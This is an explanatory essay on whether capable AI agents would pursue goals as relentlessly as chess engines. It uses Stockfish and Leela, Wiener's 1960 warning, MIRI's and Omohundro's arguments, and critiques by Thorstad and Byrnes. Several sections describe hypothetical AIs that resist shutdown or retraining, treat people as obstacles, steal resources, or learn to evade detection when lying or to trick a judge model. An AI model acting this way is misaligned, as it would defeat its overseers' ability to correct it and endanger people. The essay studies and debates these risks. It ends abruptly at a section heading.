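# Whether general AI agents would pursue goals as relentlessly as chess engines do

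## How a chess engine chooses its moves, and why it became an example in the debate

A chess engine is a computer program that takes a position on a chessboard and returns a move. The best known is Stockfish, which plays far better than any human. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts its rating at 3700 on the Elo scale, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict their results. The highest rating a human has reached is 2882.

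Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, ask how an AI would behave if it could carry out long and difficult work in the world. Some of them think the closest existing example is a chess engine, which finds a new plan whenever one is blocked and keeps playing to win. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have used the engine Stockfish in this way, while some critics deny that a chess program has goals at all. Engineers understand well how engines choose moves, so it makes sense to start there.

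### Looking ahead

At each turn, the engine lists its legal moves. These are its action set, the actions it can choose from, and White has twenty at the start of a game. The engine works out the position each move would produce, then the opponent's legal replies and the positions after those, and so builds a branching tree of possible continuations. The rules of chess serve as its world model, which is whatever a system uses to predict the results of its actions. They predict the results of the engine's own moves perfectly, but not which reply the opponent will choose, so the engine has to make an assumption about that.

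The tree grows so quickly (one move by each side gives 400 continuations) that the search has to stop before the end of the game. The engine gives each position where it stops a score, traditionally in units of about one pawn, that is positive if the position favours the engine and negative if it favours the opponent. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) explains that Stockfish up to version 11 computed this score from hand-written rules about where the pieces stood and how active they were. Version 12 added a small neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers that training tunes to fit examples. Stockfish's developers trained the network to predict the score that the old rules would give after a search of moderate depth.

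The engine then carries the numbers back up the tree using a procedure called minimax. It gives each position the value of the best available move if it is the engine's turn, or, if it is the opponent's turn, the value of the reply that is worst for the engine.

Suppose the engine has two moves, A and B, and looks one reply ahead. It examines B first and finds two replies, leading to positions worth +1 and +2. A competent opponent would choose the reply that leaves the engine with +1, so B is worth +1. The engine now turns to A, and the first reply it examines leads to a position worth −1. It can stop there. The opponent could always choose that reply, so A cannot be worth more than −1 however good the other replies turn out to be, and B already secures +1. If x stands for the replies to A that the engine never examined, then

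$$\max\bigl(\min(+1,+2),\ \min(-1,x)\bigr)=+1 \quad\text{for every value of } x.$$

This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, saves a great deal of computation and never changes the answer. Stockfish also drops lines that look hopeless and searches the moves late in its list less deeply. These shortcuts can change the answer, but Stockfish repeats the search at greater and greater depth, which gives it a chance to find what it missed.

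Maharaj and colleagues recorded Stockfish 14 reversing its evaluation of a famous composed endgame, Plaskett's Puzzle, which White can win by starting with a surprising knight check. At a depth of 30 half-moves, after a little over a minute, the engine scored White's position at −2.84 and did not list the check among its five best moves. At depth 39, after eighteen minutes, it ranked the check first, with a score of +3.99. Nothing bound the program to its earlier evaluation, which it replaced when the deeper search found a better score.

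Other mistakes last longer. The essay on Stockfish's limits shows a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human player can easily see that it is a draw, but Stockfish scores it as a win for White until its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule (a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move) would end the game. The engine plays for the highest score its search can find, which is only an estimate of who will win.

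### A learned network joined to the search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, replaced the hand-written knowledge with a much larger neural network. For any position, the network produces a policy and a value. A policy is a learned rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Here, it gives a probability for each move that remains after the program filters out illegal ones. The value is a prediction of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

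Neither output picks the move alone. The program runs a large number of simulated continuations, each starting from the current position, and at every step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest total of

$$Q + C \times P \times \frac{\sqrt{M}}{1+N}.$$

Here Q is the average value the search has found so far after the move, P is the probability the policy gave the move, N is the number of times the simulations have tried it, and M is the total number of times they have tried any move from the same position. C sets the amount of exploration and grows slowly. Early on, the search concentrates on moves the policy favours. As it tries a move more often, the second term shrinks and the choice depends more on Q. At the end, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

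Training uses the same search. AlphaZero plays millions of games against itself, and after each one the training process adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\pi^{T}\log \mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the predicted value v towards the actual result z. The second pulls the policy **p** towards π, the share of the search's visits that each move received, so the network learns to approximate the search's result without running the search. The last term only keeps the network's internal numbers θ small.

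AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that played the board game Go, started with imitation learning, in which its policy learned to predict the moves of human experts. The policy then improved through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. This second stage adjusted the policy "towards the correct goal of winning games", rather than only predicting moves accurately (Silver, 2016).

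DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's code, and volunteers built an open version called Leela Chess Zero, or Leela. It searches far fewer positions than Stockfish and relies more on its network to choose which ones to examine, so a poor estimate from the network can misdirect the search. Maharaj and colleagues tested Leela on a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, in which the winning first move is a check. The network gave that check a probability of 7.4%, and 92.5% of the 60 million positions Leela examined followed from a different first move. Leela found the forced mate only after the researchers had played the check for it.

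Stockfish and Leela are both planners, meaning that they compare the predicted results of possible actions and take the one that ranks highest under their objective. The objective is the quantity used for the ranking, which is an evaluation of the position for Stockfish and the expected result of the game for Leela.

### Why the engine never gives up

After the opponent replies, the engine repeats the procedure. It lists the legal moves in the new position, searches, compares the scores and plays the highest-scoring move. If the reply has ruined the line the engine was following, the engine simply searches from the resulting position.

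A chess engine appears determined because it repeats the same calculation, with the same objective, at every turn. It has no lasting motive. If someone stopped the program mid-game and gave the moves so far to a fresh copy on another computer, that copy would continue the attack on the enemy king. Engines do keep some earlier calculations, but only to save time.

A fresh copy of the engine needs the moves so far as well as the current board, because the history is part of the state of the game. A player can claim a draw when the same position has occurred three times, so the value of a move may depend on what happened earlier. AlphaZero's network therefore receives the placement of the pieces over the last eight half-moves, along with counts of repetitions and moves. Chess Programming Wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* describes a similar input for Leela, consisting of the current position and up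 to seven before it.

Persistence does not guarantee good play either. In March 2016, AlphaGo was beating Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, until he turned the fourth game of their match around. Kierulf writes in *Wishful Thinking* that once AlphaGo no longer had a clear path to victory, it lost points or later opportunities by making threats that Lee could easily refute. The program played badly even though it was still maximising its chance of winning.

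### What the objective leaves out

Engines that are winning can also make oddly careless moves. In August 2018 Leela beat another engine, Chiron, in a way that spectators took for mockery. The Wire reported that Leela could have forced checkmate in twenty moves but instead sacrificed its queen twice, promoted a pawn to a piece weaker than a queen, and gave away a rook and a knight before finishing the game.

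Leela gave up material in winning endgames because its developers had just connected it to part of an endgame tablebase, a database of solved positions with few pieces. That part records whether a position is won, drawn or lost, but the part that shows how to make progress was missing. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes the result. From a position with a 99% chance of winning, Leela would give up material to reach one that the tablebase listed as won, because that counted as 100%. All won positions scored the same, even if one left Leela with a queen fewer. The developers add that Leela then had to play the simplified ending on its own, and that it was not rare for it to draw or even lose.

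The objective also didn't reward winning quickly. In the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* a user complained that version 0.24.1 sacrificed pieces for nothing in winning endings and played properly only when the fifty-move rule was about to cost it the win. That is one player's impression, but the developers knew about the problem. Their next version, announced in Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020), supported networks that also predict how many moves remain, partly so that the search would choose shorter routes to a win.

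Go programs also ignore the margin of victory. Morandin, Amato and colleagues point out in *SAI* that AlphaGo and its successors maximise the probability of winning without estimating the score difference, so they choose inferior moves when ahead and often win narrowly. Simply rewarding them for points would make them weaker. For example, one move might win by half a point nine times in ten and otherwise lose by half a point, while another wins by 50 points one time in five and otherwise loses by 10. The average margins are +0.4 and +2, so a program that maximised points would choose the second move and lose four games in five.

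The claim that a chess engine never eases off is true only of the quantity it maximises. The engine may make no effort towards anything else unless someone programs it to.

People can also change how an engine treats its opponent. Minimax assumes the opponent will make the best reply, which a weak player often won't. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced a setting called contempt, which feeds the rating gap between the players into the search. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler imagines telling Leela that the opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for openings that make the most of this. Leela then adjusts its predicted chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and chooses sharper play. The setting doesn't change the policy, so the developers advise letting the search run to at least 10,000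 positions before trusting the result.

The same release has a separate setting for draws. At its normal value, chess is scored as usual. At −1.0, a draw is as bad for White as a loss, which suits a game that White must win. The draw setting changes the planner's objective, while contempt changes its world model, because contempt affects what the engine predicts will happen between these two players.

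With contempt, Leela can give strong players a piece at the start and still win. Leela's developers report in Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* that their bot LeelaKnightOdds, which begins without one of its knights, played more than 1,800 games in almost three months. In about 180 games at one minute per player plus one second a move, against strong opponents with an average rating of 2560, it won 178, drew two and lost none. Lichess' article *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows the bot retreating a knight to avoid an exchange and aiming for pawn structures that few people have studied. Some of these moves are objectively worse, and a player of Leela's strength would probably exploit them, but human opponents mostly fail to.

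### Tenacity, ruthlessness and three senses of "goal"

The word "relentless" covers two properties, and the rest of the argument depends on distinguishing them. Tenacity means returning to the same aim after each obstacle, while ruthlessness means being willing to use any means that the objective does not penalise. A hiker who finds the bridge down and looks for another crossing, but will not trample a farmer's crops to reach it, is tenacious without being ruthless. The reverse is true of a student who would cheat in an exam but drops the course as soon as cheating looks difficult.

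A chess engine is tenacious because it searches repeatedly, and ruthless because its objective includes so little. A queen counts only so far as it affects the result, so Leela will throw one away if the result stays the same. The engine can make only legal moves, so it can be ruthless only about its own pieces and its opponent's weaknesses.

Whether an engine has a goal depends on which of three things the word means.

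A behavioural goal is an outcome that a system brings about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the chess computer the standard example in his 1971 paper "Intentional Systems". In principle, one could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program, but in practice even the designers of a good one cannot do this. They can instead predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose a sensible move. Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. He held that its success was reason enough to treat the machine as having beliefs and desires, without first settling whether there was anything more behind them.

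In a stricter sense, a system has a goal only if a simple description still predicts what it does in new situations. A table that lists the best move for every position with up to seven pieces wins every winnable ending it covers, against any defence, so it has a behavioural goal within that range. But the table has no entries for positions with eight pieces, so "it plays to win" predicts nothing about them. The same description does predict an engine's play in positions that nobody has reached before, though not always, as the blocked position that Stockfish misjudges shows.

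In the strictest use of the word, a goal is an aim represented inside the system that the system consults when it chooses. In Stockfish this is the evaluation, and in Leela it is the value. Behaviour alone does not reveal whether a system has such an aim. In his book *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett recalls a programmer who said that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, yet nothing in the program stated any such rule. A represented aim can also be hard to infer from behaviour. In simplified endings, Leela's represented aim was a certified 100%, and pursuing it sometimes led to a draw.

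### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

People were arguing about what game-playing machines reveal about more powerful machines before any strong chess program existed. In May 1960, the journal *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) argued against the comfortable idea that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

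Wiener's main evidence was IBM's program for checkers (draughts). The simplest game machines, he wrote, give fixed weights to factors such as material and mobility and play the move with the highest total, which makes them seem rigid to an opponent. A learning machine stops from time to time to work out which weights would have best fitted the games it won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener said, such machines could beat the people who had programmed them, and so escaped their makers' complete control. But they were clumsy at finishing off a won game because they followed the same strategy at every stage. Leela's users made the same complaint sixty years later. Wiener also did not think that a good player should always assume the opponent will make the best reply. Nelson had beaten the continental navies by judging how inexperienced they were, and Wiener thought it legitimate for a chess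 player to exploit an opponent's known habits.

Wiener gave his warning when he turned from games to war. Nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real experience, so its makers would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points at the expense of everything else, including national survival. Wiener wrote that if a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

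Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, disagreed in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also supplied. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

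Samuel's account of his own program fits a little awkwardly with this. The abstract of his paper reports that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program, starting from the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of factors whose correct weights nobody had specified. Samuel gave the program its direction, and the program worked out the weights. So he was right about where the aim came from, and Wiener was right that the maker of a machine may be unable to foresee how it will pursue that aim. Samuel's reply does not address the stronger part of Wiener's case, the war game, in which the aim comes from the programmers, as Samuel insisted, but is still the wrong one.

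The checkers evidence was the weaker part of Wiener's argument. Even if the program could beat Samuel at checkers, he could always have switched the computer off, so Wiener needed his separate point about speed to argue that a machine could escape its maker's control. The program was also weaker than its reputation. University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls it a monumental achievement for its day that "never lived up to the billing that it received". Samuel was never persuaded by Wiener. Many years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he commented on another of Wiener's papers, which he found level-headed on the whole, and regretted Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

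## The case that capable general agents will be as relentless as a chess engine

Wiener feared a machine that would efficiently pursue a badly chosen purpose. MIRI's researchers share that fear, and they expect that what makes a sufficiently capable AI good at its work will also make it resist being corrected or switched off. MIRI's *The Problem*, which explains to general readers why the institute expects advanced AI to cause human extinction, uses the chess engine Stockfish to introduce this argument.

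MIRI defines a superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. It thinks such an AI would very probably show "goal-oriented behavior", meaning that it would persistently change the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome. This claim is only about how the AI would behave.

### From Stockfish to long tasks

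MIRI points to three features of Stockfish. It keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does, and never goes easy out of fairness or mercy. It replans at once when the opponent spoils its plan, and it looks ahead for obstacles and opportunities. People who run an engine can change its objective, as Leela's draw setting shows, but MIRI's claim is about the opponent, whose moves can't change it.

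Long-horizon tasks take a long time and involve many dependent steps, with unexpected obstacles along the way. Suppose an agent recovers from 99 of every 100 obstacles, and any obstacle it can't get past ends the task. It will finish a task with one obstacle 99% of the time, but a task with a hundred obstacles only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). An agent that reliably finishes long tasks must therefore be extremely good at recovering from obstacles.

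MIRI thinks an agent needs two things to finish a difficult task. It needs general skill at anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, and a disposition to keep going without getting distracted or losing motivation. An agent that could solve every problem in the task would still fail if it stopped partway through. MIRI compares the disposition to keep going to the way Stockfish persists in trying to win.

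This is also MIRI's answer to people who are reassured that ChatGPT doesn't seem to have goals. The same people tend to notice that ChatGPT is bad at large engineering projects and at writing a long series of books with foreshadowing. MIRI thinks the two observations are connected, and that AI systems will look more goal-oriented as companies meet customer demand by making them better at long tasks. It cites OpenAI's o1, which does more long-term planning than earlier language models and, according to MIRI, acts more tenaciously. One model is weak evidence for a general rule, but the prediction is clear enough to test.

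MIRI calls goal-orientedness "very close to necessary" for superintelligence. It does not think tenacity is sufficient, since that would make Stockfish a superintelligence. The argument that goal-orientedness is nearly necessary is strong, but it does not show how long an agent must keep the same goal. A contractor building a bridge must keep that goal through floods and strikes but can then take on a different job, whereas Stockfish has the same goal in every game.

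### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

Nate Soares of MIRI made the same argument in more detail two years before the present generation of agents. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) argued that language models' lack of apparent wants and their weakness at long tasks were "more-or-less the same fact". He was replying to people who said that the models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds.

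Soares says that an agent wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it has that outcome as a behavioural goal. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves shows a little of this kind of wanting, because it steers the board towards checkmate. Soares thinks a more general agent differs from the program only in degree.

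He admits that the connection seems almost tautological to him. If wanting an outcome just means reaching it despite obstacles, then an AI that reliably completes hard projects wants to complete them, and there is little left to dispute. But we can't infer from this definition what the AI will do when the project is over, or when someone gives it a different one. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this sense of wanting is too weak to support the usual arguments about danger.

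Yudkowsky and Soares later gave a reason to expect more than the outward appearance of wanting. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts with a thermostat that keeps a house between 70 and 74°F. The thermostat works in many kinds of weather, but it can't predict or learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever.

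Their next example is a digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre observed. The wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares then suggest, while admitting they are not experts on beavers, that a beaver can treat a leak as something to stop by whatever means work, and can look for different twigs if the first ones break.

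The more flexible animal has an advantage because it can deal with obstacles its ancestors never met. They compare a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who knows the street map. Only the driver who knows the map can plan another route when a road is closed. They argue that even a little planning is worth the larger brain it requires, since otherwise a mouse's brain would have stayed as small as a spider's. If training an AI works in a similar way, it will tend to produce a world model, a search through possible plans, and a way to judge the results. This is a claim about what is inside the system, which Soares deliberately left out of his earlier definition.

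Animals are better evidence for flexible planning than for pursuing a single aim. A beaver that kept repairing its dam while a wolf approached would soon be killed. Unlike a chess engine, animals have many aims and switch between them as circumstances change.

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024) limits the argument to a narrower class of tasks, such as curing cancer. Nobody knows the steps in advance, so people can describe the task only by its outcome, as when they tell someone to bake a cake without giving them a recipe. The obstacles in a large scientific project are too new and varied for an AI to have memorised a response to each. It must therefore be able to recognise which actions lead to success and work out new strategies as it goes.

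The report calls a goal consequentialist if success depends only on how things turn out. If G stands for achieving the goal, S for the future state of the world and A for the AI's earlier actions, then

$$P(G\mid S,A)=P(G\mid S).$$

For some goals, success depends only on the final state, however the AI reached it. Winning at chess is one example, because a checkmate counts the same whatever the engine sacrificed to get it. A rule such as "don't kill" applies to the actions themselves, and according to the report, people can specify behaviour in that way too. So the need to reach an outcome explains why an AI would be tenacious, but whether it would also be ruthless depends on what else its objective includes.

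### When a person is in the way

*The Problem* uses the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill to argue that a tenacious AI would also be ruthless. MIRI writes that, to such an AI, people who get in the way are obstacles "in the same way that a wall counts as an obstacle". The persistence that makes the AI useful on long tasks would also lead it to stop people from interfering. MIRI thinks this might be only a nuisance while the AI is less intelligent than humans, but an enormous problem once it is smarter.

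Changing the AI's goal would also be an obstacle. Suppose its developers decide they want the ball at the bottom of the hill instead. If the AI can foresee the effect of retraining, it will judge the change by its current objective, under which a future of rolling balls downhill is a failure. Shutting it down would be an obstacle too, because the ball is more likely to reach the top if the AI is still working, and MIRI stresses that the AI needs no survival instinct for this to be true.

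All this follows only if the objective gives no weight to people or their instructions. A system whose only objective is the position of the ball would treat a person in the way as it treats a wall, while the hiker at the fallen bridge would treat them differently, being tenacious without being ruthless. MIRI says that stubbornly returning to a target is good if the AI's goals are good. Its argument therefore also depends on the premise that the goals will not be the ones the developers intended.

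Soares supplied this premise as a second claim, for which he said he gave "even less argument" than for the first. He claims that an AI that does well on long tasks must robustly pursue some target, but that this may not be the target its developers trained it for or the one its users ask for. His example is human evolution. Our early ancestors wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them. Those wants happened to go along with having descendants, so an alien watching them might have thought they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The difference became obvious when humans invented birth control. Soares expects an AI to end up with a similar "tangled web of correlates" of what its programmers intended.

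The danger arises if both claims are true. Soares argues that by the time people discover the AI is pursuing something else, they will have built a machine that excels at noticing obstacles to its plans and getting around them. If they then try to shut it down, he says, they will be "just another wrench" for it to work around.

### What MIRI does not claim about chess programs

None of this implies that Stockfish might become dangerous to its users. *Chess bots do not have goals* suggested that Yudkowsky and many others believe that even a chess bot would become dangerous with enough optimisation. A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* replied that they had never heard anyone express this belief. The employee wrote that chess systems are safe because they can do so little, "not because they aren't pursuing goals".

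The employee said the chess example answers two common objections from general readers: that AI will never be better than humans at cognitive tasks, and that it will never be able to pursue goals robustly over a long time. Chess programs do both, at least within a game. The employee called the examples "just existence proofs", meaning they show only that something is possible.

Stockfish proves that a machine can pursue one end through a long series of obstacles without any feelings about it. *The Problem* also concludes that a smarter-than-human AI is "very likely" to behave like this in the world at large, and the employee agreed with a commenter who read it that way. An example can't show that such behavior is likely, so the reasoning about long tasks has to support that conclusion.

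### Omohundro's chess robot

In "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot, as distinct from an ordinary chess engine, "will indeed be dangerous unless it is designed very carefully". In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to accomplish its goal, regardless of whether its builders used neural networks or another method. He predicted that the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

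Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the robot the objective of winning as many games as possible against good players. Some invented numbers show how the argument works. The robot expects to play 100 more games and has a 0.9 chance of winning each, so it expects 90 wins. Then it learns that there is a 50% chance that someone will unplug it before the next game. It can do nothing about this, or it can prevent the unplugging at the cost of the time it would have spent on one game. Its expected wins are

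$$\begin{aligned}
\text{do nothing:}\quad & 0.5\times 100\times 0.9 = 45,\\
\text{prevent it:}\quad & 99\times 0.9 = 89.1.
\end{aligned}$$

The robot will prevent the unplugging, and with these figures it would do so whenever the risk was above 1%. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning the robot seeks it only because it helps with another aim. Omohundro adds that if the roboticist keeps trying, the robot has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, and its objective gives no negative weight to murder.

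Omohundro derives other instrumental goals in the same way. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would resist being made to value checkers as well, because that would lead it to play less chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the logic. He allows for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

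The calculation assumes that the robot's objective counts future games and that the robot can foresee being unplugged and do something about it. Neither is true of Stockfish. It evaluates only the game on the board, so the prospect of a hundred more games adds nothing to the score of any move. It also has no representation of its power supply, and no legal chess move could stop someone from unplugging it.

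The general argument does not depend on future games, though. An article in Scientific American describes a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee, and that one unfinished errand is enough to give it a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. Every version of the argument needs the second premise, and a general agent that understood its situation could satisfy it.

Omohundro also gives a reason to think that real systems will calculate like this. He uses the economic theory of expected utility, in which an agent gives each outcome a value and chooses the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. An agent whose preferences don't fit this pattern can lose resources for nothing. If you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, you will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro expects that a system able to rewrite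 itself will find and remove such weaknesses until it behaves like the rational agent in the theory.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI could end up with the drives he described, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They thought he had provided strong evidence for the weak claim, but that the strong claim needed more assumptions. Many humans do not try to become more rational, and many reject high-powered careers, so the strong claim requires either that AIs would differ from these people or that these people would change if they became superintelligent.

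Armstrong and colleagues also doubt that a system would face much pressure to become a perfect maximiser. People fall for extended warranties but rarely let anyone exploit them repeatedly, and an AI that also lost only small amounts might see little reason to change. It might even consider the change dangerous, because a maximiser sacrifices anything its objective omits. An agent that did not fully understand its own values could permanently lose some of them by adopting an incomplete objective.

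Omohundro's claim about the robot is stronger than anything MIRI says about chess programs, but he is less pessimistic about what can be done. He recommends building cooperative goals into such systems and backing them with laws and enforcement. In 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that giving AI goals aligned with human values is extremely hard, whereas MIRI's researchers think nobody is close to knowing how to do it.

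### Whether agents pursue whatever would help them

The robot prevents the unplugging because staying on would help it win more games, and because winning is all it cares about. The philosopher David Thorstad separates these two reasons in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, published in June 2026. He starts from a thesis that Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, stated in 2012. Bostrom held that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those values.

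Thorstad distinguishes two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things, such as money or power, would help with a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

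The case for catastrophe requires what Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the still stronger claim that agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank to get more money, and very few try to rule the world.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents would seek power. Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, based on counting the ways to assign values to outcomes. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down or stay on, and if it stays on it can choose between two other outcomes. The values 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six orders. Shutdown is best in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four. The more outcomes the agent can reach by staying on, the smaller the share of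 orders in which shutdown is best.

Thorstad replies that counting possible values is a poor way to predict which values an agent will have. He would help an old lady across the street, and adding robbery, blackmail and murder to his options would not make him much more likely to commit one of those crimes. The count also depends on how one describes the options. If we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave, the same theorem implies that most assignments of value favour going in.

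These objections work against anyone who thinks an agent will pursue something just because it would be useful. They are weaker against MIRI's position, which also includes a claim about what AIs will value. *Instrumental Convergence*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, describes a superintelligence that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", none of which is best served by people being happy, alive and free. Like Thorstad, such an AI has many competing goals, but none of them is a scruple that would stop it from stealing from the bank. Yudkowsky and Soares think its indifference to us is enough to make it dangerous.

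An AI's scruple against harming people might be too weak to restrain it. Suppose Omohundro's robot counts harming the roboticist as equivalent to losing 100 wins. With 100 games ahead of it, preventing the unplugging gains only 44.1 expected wins, so the robot leaves the roboticist alone. With 1,000 games ahead, the gain is 449.1, which outweighs the penalty. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping" and asks why anyone should expect developers to build and deploy an AI that has it. The example still shows that the answer depends on whether the AI's goals are open-ended, since a robot that wanted to win only ten more games would never gain enough to outweigh the penalty.

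Thorstad's main reason for doubting such extreme misalignment is that language models understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes a badly worded wish literally because it doesn't know any better. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power, and MIRI had already objected that an AI can answer an ethics test correctly without having human values.

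So the best reply to Thorstad rests on Soares's second claim, that training will give an AI targets its developers did not choose and that those targets will not include concern for people. Human evolution supports the first part of the claim better than the second. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who use birth control, which supports the first part. It also produced people who would not rob a bank, which suggests that targets nobody chose can still include concern for others.

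## The case that it depends on whether a system plans or imitates

Whether an AI's goals include concern for people may depend on how the AI got its abilities. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher at Astera, argued this in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He wrote it as a dialogue with an imaginary optimist, who objects that almost none of the minds we have seen, human or language model, are ruthless sociopaths.

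Byrnes uses that phrase to mean a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever this benefits it, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. In the later *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, he adds that such a system can make mistakes and have inconsistent preferences. It is ruthless because it doesn't care about people for their own sake.

### Two ways to do something difficult

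Byrnes begins by noting that a clod of dirt isn't ruthless, but it also can't run a company for years or invent a new field of science. An AI that chose its actions at random couldn't either. If an AI can do these things, something must explain how it finds the right actions, and Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

Byrnes uses "consequentialism" to mean searching for actions that will bring about a desired result. It covers planners such as Stockfish, and also reinforcement learning, which does much of its searching during training. These methods are designed to find whatever actions score highest, so he expects ruthless behaviour unless the designers do something to prevent it. He has no objection to ruthless programs that play chess or design chips.

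The other explanation is imitation learning. A language model spends most of its training predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in human-written text, and can then write as a skilled person might. Most people aren't ruthless, so a system that imitates them won't be ruthless by default. Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities this way, so their mostly decent behaviour doesn't change what he expects of superintelligence.

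Humans are a harder case for him because he thinks the brain works by planning and reinforcement learning. He explains this case by pointing to the social instincts evolution gave us, which make us care about other people directly. He thinks AI designers could probably achieve something similar, but that nobody yet knows how.

### How a mild objective becomes a harsh one

Byrnes claims that planning and reinforcement learning turn mild objectives into ruthless ones. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes maximising the probability that the human is happy, which forcibly drugging the human would achieve, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

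The example about lying follows from the fact that training can penalise only the lies overseers detect. Suppose a lie earns 2 extra points but loses 10 if detected. Lying then raises the expected score whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. Training will discourage lies with a higher chance of detection and encourage the others, so a system that can tell them apart will learn to avoid detection.

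One commenter thought honesty might still earn more if safe opportunities to cheat were rare and the punishment was heavy. In this example, raising the penalty to 100 points would lower the threshold to 2%. The commenter also thought keeping up two stories at once would take a lot of effort. Byrnes replied that people do this easily when they discuss the plot of a television show and then its actors, and that a superintelligence could work out what its overseers were looking for. Heavier penalties would therefore help only if the overseers' ability to detect lies kept up with the AI's ability to hide them, as the commenter expected it would.

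Developers could also have another AI judge whether the behaviour was honest, but in the FAQ Byrnes expects that a clever person paid to get high scores from a language-model judge would become very good at tricking it if she had years to practise. He also points to a long record of game-playing programs that won by exploiting flaws in the games' software.

### An either-or about superintelligence

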